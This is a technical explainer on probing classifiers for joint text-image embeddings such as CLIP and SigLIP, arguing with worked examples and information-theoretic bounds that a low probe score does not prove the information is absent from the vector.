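# Why a failed probe does not show that a text-image embedding lacks information

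## Joint text-image embeddings and probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that learns to predict a chosen property from another model's vectors. Researchers use probes to find out what information those vectors hold, such as the tense of a sentence's main verb or the number of people in a photograph. A joint text-image embedding represents both texts and images as vectors in a shared space, and image search and recommendation systems rely on it. When a probe predicts a property well, researchers usually conclude that the embedding contains information about that property. A low score is harder to interpret, and its meaning depends on how both the embedding and the probe work.

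### Training a dual encoder

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that represents a piece of data, such as a sentence or a photograph. The list is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe the aim as placing data with similar meanings near each other in that space. The individual numbers rarely have a nameable meaning, so finding out what information an embedding contains requires a special method.

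The most common way to get texts and images into one space is a dual encoder. This is a pair of neural networks, one for texts and one for images, with joint training that gives matching pairs similar vectors. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI from 400 million images and their accompanying texts. At each training step the two encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs (for CLIP, $N$ was 32,768). A linear projection, which is just multiplication by a matrix, then carries each encoder's output into the shared space. There the program computes the cosine similarity of every image vector $u$ with every text vector $v$:

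$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Comparing every text with every image in a set of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs gives an $N \times N$ table of about 1.07 billion similarities, and only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$. CLIP turns each row of the table into probabilities, one for each text in the batch:

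$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which is also learned during training. A smaller $\tau$ makes the probabilities more sensitive to small differences in similarity. The loss for image $i$ is the cross-entropy $-\log p_{ii}$, where $p_{ii}$ is the probability assigned to the matching text. The loss is zero when this probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. CLIP computes the same loss down the columns, from texts to images, and averages the two. Lowering this average moves the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

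The task is only to match each image with its whole text, not to reproduce the text's words. Radford and colleagues first tried to predict captions word for word, but gave that up because it was slow. Their captioning model took three times as long to learn the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as a simpler model that ignored word order. Switching the simpler model to the matching task made learning another four times faster. CLIP, the resulting model, can sort photographs into classes it was not specifically trained on. A user embeds the class names and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

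Dual encoders are older than CLIP. *VSE++* (Faghri, Fleet and colleagues, 2017) trained one with a shared space of 1,024 dimensions. The loss reaches zero only when the similarity of each true pair exceeds that of the most similar wrong pair in the batch by a fixed margin.

### From patches and words to one vector

A dual encoder outputs one text vector and one image vector, but each encoder computes many more vectors along the way. Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which divide the image into a grid of small squares and compute a vector, called a patch token, for each square. A version of CLIP that divides 224-by-224-pixel images into 14-by-14-pixel squares has a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 patches. In the text encoder, the tokens are words or pieces of words.

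A pooled vector is a single vector that summarises a whole image or text, and it can be made in several ways. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (*Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) for short) describes a simple case in which the image encoder averages its 256 patch vectors, the text encoder keeps only the vector of its last token, and a projection reduces each result to 256 numbers. CLIP's text encoder likewise keeps the vector at a marker that ends the text. SigLIP, Google's widely used successor to CLIP, uses attention pooling for images, as *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains. Attention pooling is a weighted average whose weights depend on the image, so some patches can count for more than others.

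With a dual encoder, a researcher who wants one vector for an image and its caption has to merge the two pooled vectors afterwards, either by averaging them number by number or by concatenating them (writing one after the other). Either result is called a merged embedding. With VSE++, an average has 1,024 numbers and a concatenation has 2,048. Dahlgren Lindström, Bensch and colleagues tried both methods when they extended probing to image-caption pairs in *Probing Multimodal Embeddings for Linguistic Properties* (2021).

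Newer models can produce a joint text-image embedding without averaging or concatenating two finished vectors. They put the image and text tokens into one sequence, run a single transformer over it and pool at the end. Words and patches can therefore affect each other's vectors inside the network, which cannot happen in a dual encoder.

### Models in use in 2025 and 2026

Both designs are in wide use. *When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) calls dual-encoder training on image-text pairs the dominant approach to visual representations that transfer across tasks. The leading family is SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues released in multilingual versions of several sizes (*SigLIP 2*, 2025). CLIP is trained to pick the text that matches an image from all the texts in a batch, while SigLIP models are trained to judge separately whether each image and text match. *A Strong Baseline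 for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026) ranked image encoders by how well they serve language models that accept pictures. SigLIP 2 variants took the first six places, and a version of the original CLIP, paired with two different language models, came 25th and 36th. Meta's Perception Encoder is another dual encoder in the CLIP style, trained on about 2.3 billion pairs according to the *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026).

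The single-transformer models include open models from Alibaba, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published in January in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*. Both take their vectors from the last token, with 2,048 numbers in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger. In March, Choi and Duerig (2026) announced Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which also covers video and audio. The technical paper *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model averages all its output tokens into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and compares it with commercial models from Amazon and Voyage. EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released openly in October 2026, also averages its output tokens but is far smaller, with 744 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers.

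### The steps of a probing experiment

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines the method formally. An original model turns an input $x$ into a vector $h$. A second dataset gives each input a label $z$ for the property of interest. The probe is a classifier that predicts $z$ from $h$.

The experimenter first runs every input through the original model, stores the vectors and sets the texts and pixels aside. The model is then frozen, so its weights do not change. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) explain in *Substance or Style* that if training on the new labels could alter the encoder, nobody could tell whether the information was in the original embedding or came from the new training. They altered ImageNet photographs in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and recolouring, and trained probes to identify the alteration from the embedding alone. Unaltered photographs formed a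 31st class.

Researchers then split the labelled vectors, training the probe on one part and scoring it on another. They often use a third part, the validation set, to choose settings such as when to stop training. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, used 100,000 sentences for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. When they probed for the tense of the main verb, they made sure no main-verb form appeared in more than one part, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising particular verbs.

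The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers and a property with $K$ possible values it computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),\qquad \mathrm{softmax}(a)_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{a_j}}$$

where $W$ is a table of $K\times d$ weights and $b$ a list of $K$ constants. Each class gets a score that is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The boundary between any two classes is flat: a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three.

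A probe with one hidden layer, the smallest kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), inserts an intermediate step:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2\big)$$

The nonlinear function $\sigma$, for example the sigmoid $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, is applied to each intermediate number and lets the probe's boundaries curve. Without it, the two matrices would combine into one and the probe would be linear again. The hidden layer also makes the probe much larger. For CLIP vectors of 768 numbers and the 31 classes of Rashtchian and colleagues, a linear probe has 23,839 adjustable numbers, while a probe with their hidden layer of 2,048 units has about 1.64 million.

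Training adjusts these numbers to lower the cross-entropy, which is the same quantity as in CLIP's training but now applies to the labels. Over $n$ training examples it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{z_i}(h_i)$$

where $p_{z_i}(h_i)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $i$. For a linear probe this is a convex problem, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. A probe with a hidden layer has no such guarantee.

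Probes are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test examples for which the class given the highest probability is correct. Accuracy means little without a comparison, and the minimum comparison is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common class. If 90% of the photographs show the outdoors, a probe for "outdoors" with 90% accuracy only matches this baseline. Conneau and colleagues balanced their classes, so their majority baseline was 50% for the two tenses and 5% for a task with 20 classes. The 31 classes of altered photographs were also equally common, so the baseline was about 3%. A one-hidden-layer probe on CLIP vectors reached 96.45% on this task. Belinkov lists stricter comparisons, including encoders with random weights and control tasks with random labels.

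### A worked example

Suppose an embedding represents each photograph with two numbers, $h=(h_1,h_2)$, and a linear probe predicts whether the photograph shows the outdoors or the indoors. After training, the probe computes a score of $2h_1$ for outdoors and $2h_2$ for indoors. We test it on five photographs that were not in the training set.

| Photograph | Vector | True label | Probability of outdoors | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
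|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.0) | outdoors | 0.88 | outdoors | 0.13 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | outdoors | 0.60 | outdoors | 0.51 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | outdoors | 0.40 | indoors | 0.91 |
| D | (0.0, 1.0) | indoors | 0.12 | indoors | 0.13 |
| E | (−0.6, 0.8) | indoors | 0.06 | indoors | 0.06 |

For photograph B the scores are 1.6 and 1.2, so the probability of outdoors is $e^{1.6}/(e^{1.6}+e^{1.2})\approx 0.60$, and the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.60\approx 0.51$ with the natural logarithm. The probe classifies four of the five photographs correctly, an accuracy of 80%. Three of the five show the outdoors, so the majority baseline is 60%. The average cross-entropy is 0.35, which, unlike accuracy, reflects the probe's much higher confidence on A than on B.

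### Where probing came from

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 studies, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on single-word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Until then, researchers had mostly evaluated word vectors by using them in larger applications.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probing classifiers in computer vision. They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of an image network and compared these probes to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places without changing it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on ImageNet fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last layer measured, with only one very small rise between them. They hoped to use probes to see what a network's layers contribute, follow the progress of training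 and find faults in badly built models.

Conneau and colleagues designed ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, ranging from surface properties such as length, through word order and grammatical structure, to tense and odd word choices. They argued that success in an application such as judging the sentiment of a film review does not reveal which information was used, because such applications involve many kinds at once. A probing task tests for one simple property, and because it needs only a vector, it can be used to compare any encoders. On the tense task, a probe reached 90.5% with vectors from one of their translation models and 89.1% with a plain average of word vectors. They explained the second result by noting that the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences, so an average over all the words was enough to reveal it.

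Rashtchian and colleagues also had content filtering in mind. People trying to get forbidden pictures past a filter often disguise them with noise, overlays or a change of style, and a probe can show whether an existing embedding retains enough detail to catch the disguised pictures.

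## What a poor probe score leaves open

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, who extended probing to image-caption pairs, urge caution with probing results, especially negative ones. They give the example of using a probe to recover the number of words in a caption from the joint embedding of the caption and its image. They argue that we would learn much less from a low score than from a high one, which would show something about how the embedding combines text and image.

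### The caption-length argument

The example rests on the assumption that a well-integrated embedding would blur the distinction between caption and image. A complex image with a short caption would then presumably get a vector that suggests a long sentence, so a probe for caption length would misjudge the caption's length.

1. An embedding that integrates text and image well blurs the distinction between what came from the caption and what came from the image.
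2. When an embedding has this blur, a probe cannot recover caption length accurately.
3. So if a probe does recover caption length accurately, the embedding is not well integrated.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a failed probe does not show that an embedding is well integrated, because the premises allow other causes of failure. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues name two. The text part of the embedding may not capture sentence length, in which case there was no length information to blur, or the classifier may be unsuitable for the task.

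They think that results from counting objects may be easier to interpret. In one version, the probe counts the concepts in the caption and image together, counting anything that appears in both only once. Suppose a caption mentions a boy and an umbrella, and the image shows a boy, an umbrella and a cow. The separate counts are two and three, and the joint count is three. An embedding that keeps text and image apart is ideal for the separate counts, but the joint count also requires matching the caption's boy to the one in the image. Success at the joint count therefore suggests that the embedding integrates text and image. Failure is again ambiguous, since even a highly integrated embedding can be unsuitable for counting. This ambiguity matters in practice because their own object-counting probes did only slightly better than the majority baseline.

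### Whether integration would hide caption length

The inference from a successful probe to poor integration is also open to doubt, because it assumes that good integration removes caption length from the vector.

Some theory supports this. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) proves that CLIP-style training can recover the factors that two modalities share. Caption length is largely not a shared factor, since people describing the same photograph will write captions of different lengths. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) shows that, in a simplified linear model, alignment loses information specific to one modality. The paper does not quantify the loss, and it acknowledges that its assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

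Real encoders trained to match images with captions still retain much that captions rarely mention. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 47 image encoders to detect how an image had been processed and which camera had taken it. Encoders trained on image-text pairs, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, generally retained the most of this information. Probes on some of them distinguished six levels of JPEG compression with over 80% accuracy, where chance is about 17%.

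Sentence length is persistent too. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, probed plain averages of word vectors for sentence length in eight ranges. They had not expected an average to encode length at all, but accuracy was between 45% and 65%, against a majority baseline of 20.1%. When they replaced every word with a random one, accuracy fell only slightly, so the choice of words was not the main clue. The main clue was probably the norm of the vector, its distance from the origin. If $n$ word vectors $w_i$ are independent, centred on zero and have an expected squared norm of $s^2$, then

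$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\right\|^2=\frac{s^2}{n}$$

The typical norm is therefore about $0.45s$ for five words and $0.22s$ for twenty. Cosine similarity ignores the norm, and a probe that receives vectors scaled to norm 1 cannot use it, though the probe may find other clues to length. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one of the 768 coordinates in normalised vectors from SONAR, a text autoencoder, had a correlation of −0.956 with text length. In BGE, a sentence encoder, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) found a correlation of 0.60 between the logarithm of a comment's length and its cosine similarity to the average direction of all comments. These are text-only models, but they show that a vector meant to represent meaning can easily retain information about length.

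A probe could also estimate caption length from the image. *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure* (2022) reports that people generally use more words for more complex objects, so an embedding that had discarded the caption might still beat the majority baseline. A fairer test would keep the image fixed and vary the caption. The dataset that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues used has at least five captions per image, and a probe that separates long captions from short ones for the same image must be using the text.

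The first premise depends on what "well integrated" means. If it means that no trace of the source remains, the premise is true by definition, but common models are not well integrated in this sense. CLIP and SigLIP align matched images and texts, yet *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that the two kinds of vector remain systematically separated. In 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, a single direction captured between 94.4% and 99.9% of the squared separation between image and text means. If "well integrated" means only that the embedding combines the content that text and image share, the premise is false. Appending the caption's word count to a perfectly integrated vector would let a probe recover the count without making the vector any less integrated. This second definition seems more useful, and under it a successful caption-length probe shows only that some information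 specific to the text has survived.

### How researchers have read low scores

Early probing studies often concluded from a failed probe that the information was missing, an inference that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues warn against. In one of two examples that Belinkov collects, Adi and colleagues start from the premise that if they cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a sentence's vector, "then this property is not encoded in the representation". They add in brackets, "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". This qualification weakens the claim considerably, because a representation can contain information in a form that is of little use.

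In the other example, *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) wrote that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". They had trained a small network to work out bracketed sums word by word, and wanted to know whether it kept a running total or used a recursive method, solving each bracket separately and storing the intermediate results. Linear probes predicted the running total with a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and true values, but the correlation for the recursive method's intermediate results was 0.52. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network was unlikely to be using a fully recursive method. This is better evidence than a low score alone, because the same kind of probe worked on the same vectors for the competing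 hypothesis, but the network could still have stored the intermediate results in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

As recently as 2025, Ramos and colleagues designed their experiments on the rule that near-random probe accuracy indicates that the embeddings do not encode the information. Their probes mostly succeeded, so few of their conclusions depended on this rule.

Surveys are now more careful about interpreting failed probes. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, noted that a probe may fail because it has too few parameters. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result "weak evidence of absence". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding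 AI from the Inside*, consider it an inappropriate use of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is not encoded. Elsewhere they write that low accuracy suggests that the information "is absent or the probe is not expressive enough", but bad labels, scarce data or a poor choice of vector can also cause it.

### One decoder and all decoders

Call any rule for guessing a property $z$ from a vector $h$ a decoder. Let $A(g)$ be the accuracy that a decoder $g$ would have on an unlimited supply of new examples, and let $m$ be the majority baseline. To show that $h$ contains information about $z$, it is enough to find one decoder that beats the baseline:

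$$\exists g:\ A(g)>m$$

Absence means that the probabilities of the different values of $z$ are the same whatever the vector. It implies something about every possible decoder:

$$\forall g:\ A(g)\le m$$

A failed probe establishes neither statement. It shows that one decoder, which one training run picked from one probe family, did no better than $m$ on one finite test set. To conclude that the whole family fails, a researcher needs reason to believe that the training data were sufficient, that training found the best member of the family and that the test set was large enough to detect a small advantage. To conclude that all decoders fail, the researcher also needs a family that includes every rule that might work.

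If accuracy is the only measure, even the failure of every decoder does not quite prove that the information is absent. Suppose 90% of photographs show the outdoors, and the probability of "outdoors" ranges from 85% to 95% depending on the vector. The best guess is always "outdoors", so no decoder exceeds 90% accuracy, even though the vector carries information. Cross-entropy can detect that information.

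Lee and colleagues recount a case in which a poor probe score was misleading. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a language model that had learned the board game Othello from records of games. The probes reached 62–75% when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when they were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Given whose turn it is, either pair of labels determines the other. Write $a=1$ for "mine" and $a=-1$ for "yours", and $b=1$ when black is to move and $b=-1$ when white is. A disc is black when $ab=1$ and white when $ab=-1$. No straight line in the $(a,b)$ plane separates the two black points from the two white ones, and the best line gets three of the four right. A linear probe can therefore fail on colour even when both $a$ and $b$ are easy to read.

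It is easier to prove that a vector lacks information from how it is built than from a failed probe. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average word vector, so no decoder given only that average can tell them apart. Yet when Adi and colleagues probed such averages for which of two words came first, they reached 70% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. They suggest that this is because some words tend to come before others in natural sentences. A probe can therefore succeed by relying on regularities in the data, even if the vector does not record the word order of each particular sentence.

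### Absent, out of reach or unused

Reports of failed probes tend to conflate three claims: that the information is absent from the vector, that the chosen family of probes cannot extract it, and that the model does not use it. The first depends only on the vector and the property. The second also depends on which classifiers the researcher allowed, and the third depends on what the model does with the vector afterwards. If the information is absent, no probe can extract it and the model cannot use it from that vector. But the information may be present even if the chosen probes cannot extract it or the model does not use it.

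A later layer of a network can compute things that a linear probe cannot, so a model may use information that the probe missed. A model can also fail to use information that a linear probe can read. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that accept pictures could extend their counting to new magnitudes. The number of objects remained linearly decodable from the visual encoding even when the models could no longer reliably translate it into a symbol.

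In a dual encoder, the use of a property has a fairly narrow meaning, namely its effect on the similarities between texts and images. Amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, offers a way to test this. For a property with two values, the researcher takes the direction $w$ that a successful linear probe has learned and removes it from the vector:

$$\tilde h=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

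If removing the direction a probe found for a property substantially changes the ranking of search results, that direction mattered. If the ranking stays the same, the search may still use the property, because the vector may also encode it elsewhere. When the probe fails, there is no direction to remove, so this method can't show whether the search uses the property.

### Rival explanations for a poor score

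A poor probe score also leaves open where the information was lost. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) fully identified a spatial relation in CLIP's text encoder from the vectors of the words that express it. The pooled vector of a single sentence had lost about half of the signal for the relation but kept 98% of the corresponding signal for colour. Someone who probed only the pooled vector might conclude that the text encoder had failed to compute the relation, when the readout had lost much of it.

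The table lists the main explanations for a poor score, and several can be true at once. For example, if averaging cancels a property that both encoders had captured, the merging caused the poor score and the merged vector lacks the property.

| Explanation | What has gone wrong | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Task or labels | The labels are wrong, ill-defined or an awkward way to divide up the property | Careful annotators disagree, or better labels raise the score with the same vectors and probe family |
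| Data | There are too few examples, or too few of the rarer classes | The score on new examples keeps rising as the training set grows |
| Classifier | The probe family lacks a suitable rule, or training did not find it | Another classifier succeeds on the same vectors and labels, but not on randomly assigned labels |
| Text part | The text encoder did not capture the property | Probes fail on all of this encoder's token vectors but succeed on another text encoder's vectors for the same captions |
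| Image part | The image encoder did not capture the property | Probes fail on all of this encoder's patch tokens but succeed on another image encoder's vectors for the same images |
| Merging | Averaging cancels the property, or concatenation adds too many irrelevant numbers | The probe succeeds on the text vector or the image vector alone but fails on the merged embedding |
| Readout | Pooling loses what the separate tokens held | The probe succeeds on the token vectors but fails on the pooled vector from the same encoder |
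| True absence | The vector under test holds no information about the property | Inputs that differ only in the property always get the same vector; failing such proof, varied probes with ample data and sound labels all fail, yet detect a comparable signal planted in the same vectors |

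## Information that is present and information a classifier can use

Whether a vector holds information about a property depends on what "information" means. Under the standard definition, which Claude Shannon gave in 1948, a failed probe can almost never show that information is absent. A newer definition, usable information, accounts for the decoder's limits, and a failed probe can be good evidence that this kind of information is missing.

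### Entropy and mutual information

Let $Y$ be the property and $Z$ the embedding vector (the $z$ and $h$ of the earlier formulas). The entropy of $Y$ measures how uncertain we are about it before seeing the vector:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_{y}p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats, each about 1.44 bits, if they are natural. A property with two equally common values has an entropy of 1 bit. The 31 equally common classes of altered photographs have an entropy of 4.95 bits, and a two-valued property that is "outdoors" 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

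The conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the vector, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$H(Y\mid Z)=\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[-\sum_y p(y\mid Z)\log_2 p(y\mid Z)\Big],\qquad I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

Mutual information lies between 0 and $H(Y)$, and it is zero only when $Y$ and $Z$ are independent. Suppose, as before, that 90% of photographs show the outdoors, and that the probability of "outdoors" is 85% given one half of the vectors and 95% given the other half. The remaining uncertainty is 0.61 bits for the first half and 0.29 for the second, which averages 0.45. The mutual information is therefore about 0.02 bits, although no decoder can beat the majority baseline.

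### The bound that a probe provides

Belinkov notes that training a probe can be seen as estimating mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, worked out how the estimate relates to the true value. Let $q(y\mid z)$ be the probability that the probe gives to class $y$ for a vector $z$, and $p(y\mid z)$ the true probability. The probe's loss on one example splits into two terms:

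$$-\log_2 q(y\mid z)=-\log_2 p(y\mid z)+\log_2\frac{p(y\mid z)}{q(y\mid z)}$$

Averaging over all examples gives the probe's expected cross-entropy $L$:

$$L=H(Y\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It cannot be negative. Since $\ln x\le x-1$, we have $\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\le\sum_y\big(q(y)-p(y)\big)=0$, and the divergence is this sum with its sign reversed, up to the choice of unit. So $L$ is at least $H(Y\mid Z)$, and

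$$I(Y;Z)\ \ge\ H(Y)-L$$

The better the probe, the tighter this lower bound. If a probe for a property with two equally common values has a loss of 0.98 bits, the vector holds at least 0.02 bits about that property and may hold the full bit. A loss above $H(Y)$ makes the bound negative and therefore useless. The loss never puts an upper limit on the mutual information, because that would require knowing the size of the divergence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone estimating mutual information should use the best-performing probe available, however complex.

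Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how loose the bound can be. They probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing vectors from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the whole sentence, with vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. If every BERT vector is unique, it identifies its word, and the word determines the fastText vector, so BERT's vectors must hold at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set.

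Sampling error adds a further complication, because $L$ is an average over unlimited new examples and a test set is finite. In the worked example with five photographs, the average loss was 0.35 nats, or 0.50 bits. With 60% outdoors the entropy is 0.97 bits, which suggests at least 0.47 bits of information, but five photographs cannot guarantee it. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard margin of error. If $F$ is the largest loss possible on a single example, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average loss $\hat L$ on $N$ test examples satisfies

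$$|\hat L-L|\ \le\ F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a probe that never gives any class a probability below 1%, $F$ is 6.6 bits. The margin at 95% confidence is then 0.09 bits with 10,000 test examples and 0.29 bits with 1,000. This is a worst case, and margins based on the observed spread of the losses are usually narrower. A lower bound is safe only after subtracting the margin, so a measured gain of 0.05 bits on 10,000 examples might be luck. The researcher also has to estimate the entropy $H(Y)$, unless they have fixed the class proportions.

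### A bit that a linear probe cannot read

The gap between the bound and the true value can be as large as the whole entropy. Let $Z=(a,b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $Y=ab$. In a concatenated text-image embedding, $a$ might record whether the caption describes an indoor or outdoor scene, and $b$ might record the same for the photograph. Then $Y$ is 1 if the caption and photograph agree and −1 if they do not.

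The entropy of $Y$ is 1 bit and the two signs together determine $Y$, so the mutual information between the signs and $Y$ is 1 bit. Neither sign alone gives any information about $Y$. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of synergistic information, which is information that a whole provides but none of its parts provides alone.

A linear probe computes a score $s=w_1a+w_2b+c$ and assigns probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to $Y=1$. Its loss on one example is $\log_2(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m=Ys$ is positive when the probe favours the correct answer.

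| $a$ | $b$ | $Y$ | Margin $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $w_1+w_2+c$ |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | $-w_1-w_2+c$ |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | $-w_1+w_2-c$ |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | $w_1-w_2-c$ |

The four margins add up to zero whatever the weights. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin, its average over the four cases is at least the loss at a margin of zero, which is $\log_2 2=1$ bit. The average equals 1 bit only if all four margins are zero, which requires $w_1=w_2=c=0$. The linear probe with the lowest loss therefore assigns a probability of 50% to every vector and gains 0 bits. More training data does not change this. But if we give the probe the product $ab$ as a third input, with a weight of 5 and the other weights at zero, every margin is 5 and the loss falls to 0.01 bits.

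As with the Othello discs, a linear rule can still get three of the four cases right, here by guessing 1 only if $a+b>1$. The probe with the score $s=a+b-1$ makes exactly these guesses, but its loss is 1.44 bits, worse than ignoring the vector. This is because a linear probe's confidence grows with distance from its boundary, and the one case it gets wrong is three times as far from the boundary as the others. The guesses still carry 0.31 bits about $Y$, since a guess of 1 is always right and a guess of −1 is right two times in three.

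Training does not optimise for this rule, because it minimises the loss and not the number of errors. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) shows more generally that training with a convex loss can miss a linear classifier that makes few errors. On a finite sample, the two-sign probe would end up with small accidental weights, and its accuracy could be 25%, 50% or 75%.

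### What an encoder can lose

An encoder computes its vector from an input $X$, so $Z=f(X)$. The data processing inequality limits what any such computation can achieve:

$$I(Y;f(X))\ \le\ I(Y;X)$$

Anyone who has $X$ can compute $f(X)$, so $f(X)$ can have less mutual information with $Y$ than $X$ does, but never more.

If the encoder is injective, meaning that it gives distinct inputs distinct vectors, it loses no information either. Each vector then belongs to exactly one input, so a function $f^{-1}$ can recover $X$ from $Z$. Applying the inequality to $f^{-1}$ gives $I(Y;X)=I(Y;f^{-1}(Z))\le I(Y;Z)$, so $I(Y;X)$ and $I(Y;Z)$ must be equal. This holds however hard $f^{-1}$ is to compute.

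Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT is injective because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual design of language models, map different prompts to different last-token vectors with probability one. For any two prompts, the distance between these vectors is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that a random draw hits it with probability zero. They constructed weights that separate the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere, and showed that gradient descent does not move the weights into the thin set. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two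 identical in any of the models they tested.

The theory is less complete for images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem. *QuoVLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, extends the result to a finite set of image-and-text inputs, provided that different inputs produce different tokens. An encoder whose output is rounded by a computer cannot be injective on all possible images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image takes up about 1.2 million bits, and a vector of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576, so many images must share a vector. But most of those images are meaningless noise, and it would be surprising if two different photographs in a probing dataset had exactly the same vector. These arguments do not cover information lost by design, such as word order when word vectors are averaged.

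### Pimentel's argument and the objection to it

Pimentel and colleagues use the data processing inequality to argue that, if BERT is injective, its vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves, and that we know this before training any probe. A perfect probe would measure a property of the language, such as how far context determines a word's part of speech, rather than anything about BERT. They write that searching for syntax in such vectors is "nonsensical" under this definition of information.

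The argument is also a strong objection to inferring from a failed probe that information is absent. If an encoder is injective, any property that the input determines is present in the vector. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when probes on language models fail, "it is not because the information is missing".

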